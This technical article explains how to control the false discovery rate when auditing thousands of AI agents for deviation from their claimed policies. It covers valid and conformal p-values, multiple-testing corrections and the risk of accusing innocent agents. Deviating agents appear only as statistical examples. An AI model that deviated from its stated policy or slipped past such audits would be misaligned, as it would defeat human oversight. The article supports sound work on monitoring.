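# False discovery rate control when auditing large fleets of AI agents

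## Why testing many agents at once produces false accusations

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all the findings from a batch of statistical tests. Benjamini and Hochberg defined it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) and gave a simple procedure for keeping it below a chosen level. The FDR is now the usual standard of error in fields where one study tests thousands of hypotheses, especially genomics.

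The same problem arises with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions such as placing orders, querying databases or sending messages. An operator may run thousands of them, and a customer or regulator may want to know whether each one behaves as the operator says. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes the FDR as the measure of reliability for automated searches of this kind. It reports false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 when language models did the searching without statistical correction.

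### What the auditor tests

A fleet is all the agents that one audit covers. Each agent has a claimed policy, the behaviour that it or its operator says it follows. This policy is usually probabilistic, meaning that in a given situation the agent may take different actions, each with some probability. The auditor checks a record of the agent's actions against the claimed policy. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls this task compliance testing, and gives as examples the risk policies of automated trading systems and the coordination rules of self-driving cars. The task is statistical because the agent's actions are random, so seeing it take an allowed action once is weak evidence of whether it follows the policy.

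Suppose an operator says that a purchasing agent chooses between two suppliers by flipping a fair coin for each order. Over 100 orders, the agent picks the first supplier 61 times. The null hypothesis is that the agent follows its claimed policy. If the null is true, the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.035. This probability is the p-value. More generally, a valid p-value is any number computed from the record that, under the null, has probability at most t of being t or less, for every t between 0 and 1. An auditor working at the 5% level rejects the null, and so accuses the agent, when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

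The false positive rate of such a test is the share of innocent agents that it flags, which is at most 5% here. Its power is the probability that it detects a real deviation, which depends on how long the record is and how large the deviation is. With 100 orders, the test will almost always detect an agent that picks one supplier 90% of the time, but will rarely detect one that picks it 51% of the time.

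*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) explains that a p-value describes what would happen if there were no real effect. The purchasing agent's p-value of 0.035 means that an agent flipping a fair coin would show a split at least as lopsided as 61 to 39 about 3.5% of the time. Among 9,900 such agents, about 350 would show a split that lopsided. Most of the trouble with large audits comes from misreading the 0.035 as a 3.5% chance that the purchasing agent is innocent.

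### A fleet of 10,000

Suppose 100 agents in a fleet of 10,000 deviate from their claimed policies. The auditor tests every agent at the 5% level, with 80% power to detect the deviations. By chance, 5% of the 9,900 innocent agents fail, or 495, while the auditor catches 80 of the 100 deviators.

| | Not accused | Accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its claimed policy | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
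| Deviates | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 9,425 | 575 | 10,000 |

So 495 of the 575 accusations, or 86%, are false. These are expected counts, assuming the p-values hit their nominal rate exactly, and the counts in a real audit would vary around them. The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. Colquhoun works through the same figures for a test of mild cognitive impairment, which affects about 1% of the population, and concludes that the test is useless for mass screening even though its accuracy sounds respectable.

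The test is working as designed. It accuses only 5% of the innocent agents, but because they outnumber deviators 99 to 1, they make up 86% of the accused. That share depends heavily on how common deviation is. With 1,000 deviators in the fleet, the auditor would make 450 false accusations and 800 true ones, so 36% would be false. With 5,000 deviators, less than 6% would be false. With none, the auditor would still accuse about 500 agents, all innocent. Low power also raises the false share. If the test caught only 20 of the original 100 deviators, 96% of the accusations would be false.

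The share of accusations that are false does not depend on the size of the fleet if the proportion of deviators stays the same. A fleet of 1,000 with 10 deviators gives the same 86%. But a larger fleet increases both the number of innocent agents accused and the chance of accusing at least one. For independent tests at the 5% level, *Multiplicity, Selection, and Modern Statistical Inference* (Zhang, 2026) gives that chance as 1 − 0.95^m₀, where m₀ is the number of innocent agents. The chance is 5% for one innocent agent and more than half for 14. For 9,900, it equals 1 to about 220 decimal places.

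Looking only at the most damning record does not prevent false accusations. Zhang finds that in 20,000 independent tests where every null hypothesis is true, there is an 18% chance that the smallest p-value is 0.00001 or below. An accuser who saw only that record would think the evidence was overwhelming.

In a large fleet, the number of failed tests can indicate that some agents are deviating, but not which ones. If all 10,000 agents were innocent and their tests independent, the auditor would expect 500 to fail, with a standard deviation of about 22. A count of 575 is more than three standard deviations above that, which is good evidence that at least one agent is deviating.

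### Error rates for a whole audit

To do better, the auditor needs an error rate that refers to the audit as a whole, or more exactly to a family, the set of tests over which the guarantee is meant to hold. Here the family is all 10,000 tests. Write V for the number of innocent agents accused and R for the total number of accusations. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making even one false accusation:

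FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of one audit's accusations that are false, counted as zero if there are none:

FDP = V / max(R, 1)

The false discovery rate is its expected value:

FDR = E[FDP] = E[V / max(R, 1)]

In the fleet above, V is 495 and R is 575, so the FDP is 0.86. The auditor sees R but never V, and so cannot observe the FDP of the audit just completed. (The label "false discovery rate" also has a second use. Colquhoun applied it to the chance that a single significant result is wrong, and later wrote, in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015), that this might have been a mistake, because people who work on multiple comparisons use the same term in a different context.)

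The FDP is zero when V is zero and never exceeds one, so the FDR is at most the familywise error rate. Any method that controls the familywise error rate therefore also controls the FDR. The two rates are equal in a fleet with no deviators, because every accusation is then false and the FDP is one whenever the auditor makes any.

The guarantee concerns the average proportion of accusations that are false because no auditor can control that proportion in every study. Benjamini and Hochberg say such control would be most desirable but is impossible. If every agent in the fleet is innocent, a single accusation makes the proportion 100%. An auditor who is ever willing to accuse an agent can make this outcome rare but can't rule it out.

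### The Bonferroni correction and its price

The oldest way to control the familywise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error budget equally among the tests. With a budget of 5% and 10,000 agents, it lowers the threshold for each p-value from 0.05 to 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. Each innocent agent then has at most a 0.000005 chance of failing. If 9,900 of the agents are innocent, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, 9,900 × 0.000005 = 0.0495. This bound does not require independence, so the guarantee holds even if the agents are copies of one model and tend to fail together.

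The Bonferroni correction makes the auditor miss more deviators. Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size*, calculated the loss of power for test statistics that follow a normal distribution, which covers most common tests on large samples. One test at the 5% level requires a result at least 1.96 standard errors from the value expected under the null hypothesis. With 10,000 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises this threshold to 4.56 standard errors, which reduces the power of a test from 80% to 3.9%. In the running example, the auditor would catch about 4 of the 100 deviators.

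More data can restore the lost power. By Lazzeroni and Ray's figures, keeping 80% power across 10,000 tests takes about 3.7 times as much data per test as a single test would need, so an auditor who had planned on 100 actions from each agent would need about 370. The requirement grows more slowly as the number of tests rises. Going from one test to ten requires about 70% more data per test, while going from 10,000 to a million requires only about 36% more. Familywise control of a very large fleet may therefore be practical where agents readily produce long logs, but it severely reduces power where records are short and nobody can lengthen them.

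A refinement by the statistician Sture Holm recovers some power without weakening the error guarantee. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/m (where α is the error budget and m is the number of tests), the second with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression testing of AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, applies this correction across its test scenarios. The correction makes little difference for a large fleet with few deviators. With 10,000 tests and an α of 0.05, four accusations move the threshold only from 0.05/10,000 to 0.05/9,996.

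Controlling the FDR instead allows a looser threshold, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure calculates from all the p-values together. The size of the gain depends on the data. The textbook chapter *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates* compares Holm's method with FDR control on a study of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. With both error rates set at 10%, Holm's method picks out 7 genes and FDR control picks out 28.

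Hospital audits show the same ordering, and they resemble a fleet audit more closely because each test concerns somebody's conduct. *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units* covers the years 2000 to 2010. Uncorrected 95% limits flagged 15 units, nine for high mortality and six for low. FDR control at 5% flagged seven, all with high mortality, and the Bonferroni limits were stricter still.

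### What an FDR guarantee leaves open

Controlling the FDR at 5% means that the false share of accusations would average at most 5% over many repetitions of the audit, but the share in any one audit can be far higher. For example, a procedure that accuses no innocent agents in 19 of every 20 audits, and only innocent ones in the other, has an FDR of exactly 5%.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of innocent agents accused, because that number can grow with the list of accused agents. If the auditor correctly accuses 80 deviators, a 5% share of false accusations allows 4 innocent agents on the list. If 2,000 agents deviated and the auditor caught 1,600 of them, the same share would allow 84.

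The FDR describes an accusation drawn at random from the list, and some accusations have weaker evidence than others. The misreading most likely to do harm is to take a 5% FDR to mean that each agent on the list is guilty with probability 95%. *The edge of discovery* (Soloff, Xiang and Fithian, 2022) reran the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper and examined the weakest finding in each run, the one with the largest p-value that still made the list. In some settings that finding was false more than 30% of the time, although the FDR stayed at 5%.

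The quantity that does apply to a single agent is the local false discovery rate, the probability that an agent is innocent given its own p-value:

lfdr(t) = P(innocent | p-value = t) = π₀ / f(t)

Here π₀ is the proportion of innocent agents in the fleet, and f(t) is the density of p-values at t across the whole fleet. The formula assumes that innocent agents' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the running example, π₀ is 0.99. If the test statistics are normal and the deviations are all the size that gives 80% power, an agent with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a 98% chance of being innocent, and an agent with a p-value of 0.000005 has a chance of just under 3%. Both are on the same uncorrected list of 575 agents, whose average chance of being innocent is 86%.

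An auditor seldom knows π₀ or f and has to estimate them or make assumptions about them. Soloff and colleagues offer a procedure that limits the chance that the weakest accusation is false, assuming only that smaller p-values are stronger evidence of deviation. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is appealing in large part because it needs no model of how deviators behave, but it limits the expected share of false accusations across the whole list, not the chance that any particular accusation is false.

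### Lists for investigation and accusations that punish

Whether the false discovery rate (FDR) is the right thing to control depends on what happens to the agents on the list. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend it for screening, where a more careful second phase follows. Their example is a search through chemicals for potential drugs. The searcher wants as many real candidates as possible and can accept a few false leads, as long as there aren't enough to bog down the follow-up work. An audit is similar if it hands its list to human investigators, who pull the full logs and rerun the agents. They can use a list of 84 agents that includes 4 innocent ones. The uncorrected list of 575 would waste most of their time, and the Bonferroni list of 4 would leave nearly all the deviating agents running.

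FDR control can also detect deviations sooner than familywise control. Gauthier and colleagues built monitors for repeated play in a game that raise an alarm once the evidence of deviation is strong enough. In each of 300 simulated runs of a small game with two weak deviations, the FDR version raised its alarm no later than the familywise version.

Familywise control is appropriate when even one false accusation would be unacceptable. Sometimes this is because a single error makes the overall verdict wrong. *AgentAssay*, for example, fails an entire test suite if any scenario in it fails, so a familywise correction is the natural choice. More often, the reason is the harm an accusation does. If each accusation automatically suspends an agent, ends a contract or puts an operator's name in a public notice, an innocent party suffers the full harm of a false one, however accurate the rest of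 the list is. Zhang likewise recommends familywise control when one false claim can lead to an expensive experiment or a regulatory conclusion.

An accuser can also weigh the harm of a false accusation against the benefit of a true one. Soloff and colleagues show that if the harm is ω times the benefit, the accuser should accuse only agents whose local false discovery rate is at most 1/(1 + ω). For ω = 19, the limit is 5% for each accused agent, which is much stricter than 5% on average.

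In practice, an investigation can itself act as a punishment. *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits*, a study of the charts that health regulators use to spot outlying hospitals, notes that a provider outside the limits is usually investigated whether or not the chart was right, which can have important consequences for the provider. Similarly, an operator whose agents land on a list "for investigation only" may well lose customers. One way to limit the damage is to keep the first list private and retest the agents on it, using fresh records and familywise control. For a list of 100, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, compared with 0.000005 for a fleet of 10,000. By Lazzeroni and Ray's figures, 80% power at 0.0005 takes about 2.4 times as much data per agent as a single test, and the auditor needs to collect it for only 100 agents.

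## Turning an agent's record into a valid p-value

Corrections for multiple testing assume the p-values are valid. If innocent agents get p-values below 0.001 more often than one time in a thousand, no later step can correct this. So the auditor first has to compute a valid p-value from each agent's log. This is easy when the claimed policy states a probability and much harder otherwise.

### Claims that state a rate

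Suppose an agent should ask the customer to confirm each payment, and its operator says that it skips this step in 2% of sessions. The auditor examines 200 sessions and finds 12 skips, where the claim predicts 4. If every session carries an independent 2% chance of a skip, the number of skips X follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value is the probability of seeing 12 or more:

p = P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200−k), summed from k = 12 to 200, ≈ 0.0008

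The sum covers only high counts because it isn't a problem if an agent skips confirmation less often than it claims. The same sum also tests the looser claim "at most 2%", since a lower true rate makes 12 or more skips less likely. Madras and colleagues phrase their null hypotheses this way, for example that a model's summaries of famous novels exceed 100 words at most 20% of the time.

Because skips are counted in whole numbers, the p-value can take only certain values. Nine skips give 0.020 and ten give 0.0075, so a test at the 1% level flags agents with ten or more skips and has a false positive rate of 0.75%. The p-value is still valid because this rate is below 1%, a difference that favours the agent.

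Independence between sessions matters much more. Suppose each customer opens two sessions and the agent treats both the same way. The 200 sessions then contain only 100 separate choices, 6 of which were skips, and the p-value rises about twentyfold, to 0.015. Madras and colleagues assume that a model's output depends only on the current query, which holds for a fixed model that starts afresh each time. An agent that carries memory from one session to the next can break this assumption. The auditor must also choose the sessions without regard to what happened in them and fix their number in advance. E-values, a different measure of evidence, can relax the second requirement.

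### Reference runs in place of a formula

Many claims come with no rate at all. An operator may say that its agent negotiates in good faith, or uses customer records only for the task at hand. The auditor can still give each record a suspicion score and compare it with the scores of n reference runs, which are records from agents that follow the policy. The comparison gives a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of reference runs scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

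With 999 reference runs, 7 of which score at least as high as the agent, p is 8/1,000, or 0.008.

The argument for this formula uses only ranks. If the agent is innocent, its run is exchangeable with the reference runs, meaning every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. Its score then has an 8 in 1,000 chance of being among the top eight. Zhang notes that ties between scores only make the test more conservative.

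The "1 +" in the formula counts the agent's own run. Without it, as Mary and Roquain (2021) explain in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, an agent that outscores every reference run gets a p-value of zero and is accused at any threshold. Each innocent agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of outscoring all 999 reference runs, so on average the fleet would contain about ten innocent agents with p-values of zero.

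The p-value is valid even if the score is poor. A useless score ranks deviators no higher than innocent agents, so the auditor loses power but doesn't make extra false accusations. But the auditor needs to choose the score without using the reference runs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, do this by splitting their clean data in two, training the scoring model on one part and computing the reference scores on the other.

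Exchangeability is the condition most likely to fail in practice. Whether the reference runs come from a vetted copy of the agent, run on demand, or from an archive of logs that experts have cleared, they need to resemble the agent's runs in task mix, tools, length, period and everything else except the deviation. If the archive dates from a quiet month and the agent worked through a busy one, the p-value also reflects the difference between the months. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that uses conformal p-values to check the claims of AI agents in energy systems, warns that exchangeability can fail under seasonal drift or after a change to an agent, and so also tests its error rates empirically. Zhang describes weighted conformal methods that correct for a known difference between the two sets of data. If the auditor has to estimate the weights, errors in them affect the guarantee.

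### Why a suspicion score is not a p-value

A language model's suspicion scores need calibration before they can be used as p-values. If the model rates a log 97 out of 100 for suspicion, the remaining 0.03 is not a p-value, because it isn't based on how often innocent agents score that high. The model may, for example, give refund work high scores whichever agent handles it. If 10% of innocent refund agents score 97 or more, the p-value for a refund agent with that score should be about 0.1. Asking the model for a probability of innocence, or directly for a p-value, has the same problem. The remedy is to put the same model's ratings of reference runs into the conformal formula.

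*E-valuator* (2025) tested a related correction on verifiers, which are models that score an agent's work during a run. Thresholds on the raw scores did not generally keep the false alarm rate, the share of would-be successful runs that were flagged, within its target. The calibrated version did so at every target level tried on three sets of test questions (GSM8k, MMLU-Pro and AIME).

### How many reference runs a fleet needs

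A conformal p-value computed from n reference runs is at least 1/(n + 1), the value for an agent that outscores every reference run. A single test at the 5% level needs only 19 reference runs, but in an audit of a large fleet, this minimum can be too high to flag any agent.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which a later section explains, accuses a list of k agents only if each of them has a p-value of at most αk/m, where m is the number of tests and α the FDR level. The smallest possible p-value has to fit under that threshold:

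1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m, so n + 1 ≥ m/(αk)

For the fleet of 10,000 at an FDR of 5%, the requirement depends on the length of the list as follows.

| Agents on the list | p-value each one needs | Reference runs needed (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 20,000 |
| 80 | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

An auditor with 999 reference runs would almost certainly accuse nobody. The list would need 200 agents that outscore every reference run. Even if all 100 deviators did so, only about ten innocent agents would be expected to join them by chance. With 2,499 reference runs, the list would need 80 such agents, which is just possible. About four innocent agents would be expected to outscore every reference run, so 76 of the 100 deviators would have to do so as well.

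Mary and Roquain reach the same figure, m/(αk), as a rule of thumb for how many reference runs are needed to do nearly as well as knowing the null exactly, where k is the number of deviators that the exact test could detect. They also show that when reference runs are scarce relative to the number of tests, no method that relies on them can both control the FDR and match the power of the exact test in every fleet.

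Reference runs take more work than the table suggests, because each one must be the same kind of thing as the record it is compared with. If each agent's score summarises 200 sessions, 200,000 reference runs require 40 million sessions. A stated rate removes the need for reference runs. Under the 2% claim, 16 skips in 200 sessions give a p-value of about 0.000003, which is low enough to accuse an agent even if no other agent is accused. Auditors can therefore save a great deal of work if they can persuade an operator to state its policy as a rate for some countable act.

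### One reference set for the whole fleet

Collecting a separate reference set for each agent is impractical, and dividing one set among them leaves too few runs for each. Splitting 200,000 runs among 10,000 agents gives each agent 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The agents therefore share one set, which makes their p-values dependent. If the reference runs have unusually low scores, every agent in the fleet looks more suspicious.

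Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two innocent agents have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of reference runs. With 2,499 reference runs, that is only 0.0004. But a fleet of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, and in some methods the small correlations add up. One such method is Fisher's combination test, which combines all the p-values into a single test of whether any agent deviates. With three times as many tests as reference runs, its false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. For 10,000 agents and 2,500 reference runs, Bates and colleagues' formula gives about 23%.

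The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR because the dependence between the p-values is positive. To show this, Zhang pools an innocent agent's score with the reference scores. If the agent's p-value is large, its score is among the lowest in the pool, so the higher scores are left as references for the other agents, whose p-values can then only stay the same or go up. Bates and colleagues prove that under this kind of dependence the procedure keeps the FDR at or below α times the share of innocent agents, a bound of 4.95% in the running fleet. Mary and Roquain show that the FDR equals this bound exactly when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number, as it is with 199,999 reference runs.

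These results average over all the reference sets that the auditor might have drawn, but the auditor has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the false positive rate across reference sets. With 2,499 runs and a threshold of 0.0004, the rate averages 0.0004, but about 13.5% of reference sets produce at least double that. An auditor with such a set would expect eight or more innocent agents to pass the threshold instead of four, and would expect the same excess in every audit that reused the set. More reference runs reduce this variation. With 199,999 runs, the rate at that threshold typically differs from its average by only about 11%.

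Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. The adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 1/n to about 4.6/n. For the fleet in the running example, flagging 80 agents would then take about 11,500 reference runs, and flagging only one would take more than 900,000. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses the same weakness by bounding the false discovery proportion itself rather than its average.

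### A null that is slightly too narrow

A small error in the null hypothesis that does little harm in one test does a lot across ten thousand. Suppose every agent in the fleet claims to skip confirmation in 2% of sessions and has a record of 200 sessions. A language model reads the logs and marks the skips, but it also wrongly marks 1% of the sessions where the agent did ask for confirmation. An agent whose true rate is 2% then appears to skip confirmation in 2.98% of its sessions, while the auditor still computes p-values for 2%.

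| Innocent agents, out of 9,900 | Correct labels | 1% of compliant sessions mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| p-value of 0.05 or less (8 or more skips) | about 490 | about 2,460 |
| p-value of 0.0008 or less (12 or more skips) | about 8 | about 174 |

Controlling the FDR gives no protection here. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, run at a nominal 5%, rejects at the p-value for 12 skips once 158 agents have a p-value that low, so it would flag all 174 innocent agents. Even if it also flagged all 100 deviators, more than 60% of the flagged agents would be innocent. Longer records make the problem worse because they make the test more sensitive to the labelling error. With 2,000 sessions per agent, over 80% of innocent agents would fail at the 5% level. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) similarly warn in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* that labels supplied by language models can cause substantial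 bias and invalid confidence intervals even when they are fairly accurate.

Labelling is one of many ways the null can go wrong. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, lists four, mostly from studies of genes, and each has a counterpart in a fleet. The mathematical model of the data may be false. Observations within one record may be correlated, as in the paired sessions example. Correlation between records can make the spread of results across innocent cases wider or narrower than theory predicts, even if the null is right for each individual case. And the cases may differ in ways that nobody recorded. If the fleet's average skip rate is 2% but one agent's difficult customers make 4% normal for it, that agent has an 11% chance of 12 or more skips, rather than the 0.08% calculated from the fleet average.

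Efron's education example comes closest to an audit of conduct. It tests whether the gap in mathematics pass rates between advantaged and disadvantaged students at each of 3,748 California high schools differs from the typical gap. In theory, the test statistics for ordinary schools should have a standard deviation of 1, but the observed value was about 1.5. Using the theoretical value produced eight times as many "significant" schools as using the observed one, a result Efron calls completely untrustworthy.

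### Estimating the null from the fleet itself

Efron's remedy is to estimate ordinary variation from the bulk of the cases. The auditor converts each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard deviations at which a normal distribution would give that p-value. A histogram of 10,000 z-scores should have a central peak with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the peak has a different center or width, the auditor fits a normal curve to it, which Efron calls the empirical null, and recomputes every p-value from that curve. The method assumes that most of the z-scores near zero come from innocent cases.

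The agent with 12 skips in 200 has a z-score of 3.16. In a fleet whose peak was centred on zero and as wide as that of the California schools, its p-value would rise from 0.0008 to about 0.019, making the evidence against it much weaker. A similar correction removed every discovery in a well-known comparison of two kinds of hereditary breast cancer, where the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 107 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical one. The correction can also add discoveries when the peak is narrower than theory predicts, as in a study of HIV where the number rose from 22 to 180.

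The histogram is useful even to an auditor who prefers the theoretical null. Efron simulated 1,000 studies with correlated null cases and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10%. The share of false discoveries averaged 9.1% across all the studies, which is within the 10% limit. But it averaged 29% in the 5% of studies with the widest histograms and 3% in the 5% with the narrowest, so an auditor can use the width to judge which lists of discoveries to distrust.

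The empirical null needs many cases, at least hundreds according to *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007). It also makes the estimated false discovery rates two or three times less precise near the decision threshold. The results depend on how the auditor fits the null. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) compares several empirical nulls on one dataset and gets from 102 to 240 discoveries at the same nominal FDR. The paper's own method estimates the null from negative controls, which are cases known in advance to have no effect. An auditor could do the same by including agents known to follow the policy among those under test.

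More seriously, the method tests a different hypothesis. The original null is that an agent follows its claimed policy, while the empirical null is that it behaves like most of the fleet. If all 10,000 agents run on one model and an update makes them all skip confirmation in 6% of sessions, the peak moves to 6% and no agent stands out. If only 6,000 do, the 4,000 that still keep to 2% become the outliers.

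Efron assumes that at least 90% of cases are null. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, examine how far this assumption can be relaxed when the null is a normal curve of unknown centre and width. More than half the cases must be null for the problem to make sense. For an estimated null to control the FDR and match the power of the true one, the number of deviators must be small compared with m/log(m), where m is again the number of tests. That is about 1,090 for a fleet of 10,000, so 100 deviators are comfortably within the limit but 1,000 are not. The result is for very large numbers of tests, so 1,090 is only a guide. Roquain and Verzelen call the blind use of such methods questionable once around 10% of cases are non-null. They also point out that keeping a wrong theoretical null can do more damage than failing to correct for multiple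 testing, so neither the estimated nor the theoretical null is a safe default.

If the fleet's peak is at 3% and the operator claims 2%, either the measurement is off or the fleet as a whole is breaking its policy. The fleet's own data can't establish which, so the auditor should check a sample of the marked sessions by hand before replacing the claimed rate with the observed one.

### A precedent from New York policing

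Ridgeway and MacDonald (2009), in *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias*, faced nearly the same problem with people. They wanted to use about 500,000 stops made in New York City in 2006 to flag police officers who stopped black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than they should. No policy states what share of an officer's stops should involve these pedestrians. Comparing an officer's stops with the city's population would mainly reflect the officer's neighbourhood and shift.

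So the study built a separate benchmark for each officer out of other officers' stops. It gave more weight to stops that resembled the officer's own, so that the weighted set matched the officer's stops in features such as time and place. This is called propensity score weighting. A regression then adjusted for remaining differences. The combination is "doubly robust" because the comparison is sound if either the weighting or the regression is correct. The study turned each officer's difference from the benchmark into a test statistic and used the false discovery rate to decide whom to flag.

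Ridgeway and MacDonald flagged 15 of nearly 3,000 officers who regularly made stops. An uncorrected one-sided test at the 5% level would have flagged about 150 even if every officer had matched the benchmark.

An auditor could build the same kind of benchmark for a purchasing agent from other agents' orders, weighted to match that agent's products, clients and dates. The police study could not detect a bias that all the officers shared, and this comparison would have the same limitation. Unlike a police department, though, the auditor could also run a vetted copy of the agent on the same orders.

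## Choosing what to count: agents, sessions or action types

An FDR guarantee covers one kind of finding in one family of tests. If the auditor computes it over sessions, it limits the false share of flagged sessions but does not cover the agents that ran them. Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues point out in *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries*, a paper on genetic studies, that controlling the FDR requires first deciding what counts as a discovery.

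Each of the 10,000 agents might take 50 types of action, such as issuing a refund, querying a database or emailing a customer, so testing every agent on every type requires 500,000 tests. The auditor could report agents, action types that go wrong across the fleet, or individual pairs of an agent and an action type.

### How 5% of sessions becomes 83% of agents

Suppose an auditor flags 1,000 sessions, of which 950 are real deviations and 50 are false alarms. The real deviations all come from 10 agents that deviate constantly, while each false alarm involves a different innocent agent. The auditor then accuses every agent that has a flagged session.

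| | Flagged | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Agents | 60 | 50 | 83% |

A deviating agent may produce 95 true flags but adds only one name to the list of accused agents, whereas false flags are scattered across the fleet, so nearly every one adds another innocent agent. More misconduct by the same 10 agents would therefore increase the list's share of innocent agents. If they had produced 1,900 true flags, a 5% false share would have allowed 100 false flags, enough to put up to 100 innocent agents on the list.

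The effect is milder in the running example but still serious. Suppose each of the 100 deviators breaks its policy on 10 of its 50 action types, and the auditor runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on all 500,000 tests at 5%. With 80% power, it flags about 842 tests, 42 of them falsely. Almost all of the 42 false flags fall on different innocent agents, so about 30% of the accused agents are innocent. Peterson and colleagues simulated a similar case with 3,000 genetic variants and 100 traits, where only 60 variants had an effect. Pooling all 300,000 tests kept the false share of individual findings within 5%, but not the false share of variants reported.

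If the auditor runs the procedure separately on each agent's 50 tests and the tests are independent, each innocent agent has a 5% chance of at least one flag. The auditor would still accuse about 495 innocent agents, as many as with one uncorrected test per agent.

### One p-value per agent

The simplest remedy is to combine each agent's tests into one p-value and then correct for 10,000 agents instead of 500,000 tests. A common way to do this is Simes' method. The auditor sorts the agent's 50 p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the kth by 50/k, and takes the smallest result:

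p(agent) = min over k of 50 × p₍ₖ₎ / k

If an agent's three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0005 and 0.0006 and the rest are unremarkable, the products are 0.02, 0.0125 and 0.01, and the agent's p-value is 0.01.

For a list of 80 agents, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.0004. An agent can reach it with one action type that has a p-value of 0.000008, or with ten that each have a p-value of 0.00008. An innocent agent with a single p-value of 0.00005 would be on the pooled list above, where the threshold is about 0.00008, but its combined p-value of 0.0025 keeps it off the list of agents.

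Simes' method is valid if the agent's tests are independent or positively dependent. If neither is plausible, Zhang recommends a more cautious combination, such as 50 times the smallest p-value. Both methods work best when a few results are strong. An agent with a p-value of 0.2 on every action type gets a combined p-value of 0.2 from Simes' method, but about 0.0001 from Fisher's, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. Peterson and colleagues suggest Fisher's method for modest effects spread over many tests, provided the tests are independent. Tests of an agent's different action types may not be independent, since one difficult customer can affect several of them.

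### Agents first, then action types

An operator whose agent is flagged will want to know what the agent did wrong. Testing the 50 action types within each flagged agent at the usual 5% level is too lenient, because the auditor picked those agents for their extreme p-values and would be using the same p-values again.

Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, show how large the resulting error can be. They take 100 families of two tests in which every null is true, select the families with at least one p-value below 0.05, and apply a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level within each selected family. This selects about 10% of the families, and on average about half of those contain a false finding.

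Their remedy is to multiply the level by the share of families selected. If the auditor selects R families out of m, the level within each is Rq/m, where q is the target. Peterson and colleagues build this into a procedure that goes as follows for the running example:

1. Combine each agent's 50 p-values with Simes' method.
2. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the 10,000 combined p-values at 5%. Suppose this accuses 80 agents.
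3. Within each accused agent, apply the procedure to the 50 action types at 0.05 × 80/10,000 = 0.0004.

The last step flags a single action type only if its p-value is at most 0.000008, or ten types if all ten p-values are at most 0.00008. The same thresholds determine which agents are listed, so every listed agent has at least one flagged action type.

The last step uses a level as strict as 0.0004 because errors from choosing which agents to accuse already take up almost all of the 5% limit. About 4 of the 80 accused agents are innocent, and anything the auditor reports about them is false, which alone brings the average false share per accused agent to about 5%. Testing the other 76 at an unadjusted 5% would add nearly 4 percentage points if each deviates on 10 of its 50 action types.

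The guarantee applies to this average, which can differ greatly from the overall false share of action types named. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example that can be adapted to agents. An auditor accuses 40 agents. For 36 of them it names one action type each, all correctly, and for each of the other 4 it names ten, five of them wrongly. The average false share is 5%, but 20 of the 76 action types named are wrong (26%). In a second example, the overall share is 5% and the average is 25%. The average is more relevant to an operator responsible for one agent, and the overall share is more relevant to an engineering team working through every reported fault.

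The two-stage procedure also requires agents to be independent or to have a suitable form of positive dependence. The next section discusses this requirement for copies of one model. The procedure is weakest at detecting an agent that deviates on a single action type, because nothing else in the agent's record helps get the agent flagged. But it can find more of the deviations by agents that deviate seriously. When Peterson and colleagues reanalysed data on flowering in the plant *Arabidopsis*, the two-stage procedure identified fewer genetic variants than the pooled analysis (131 against 139) but more links between variants and traits (174 against 161).

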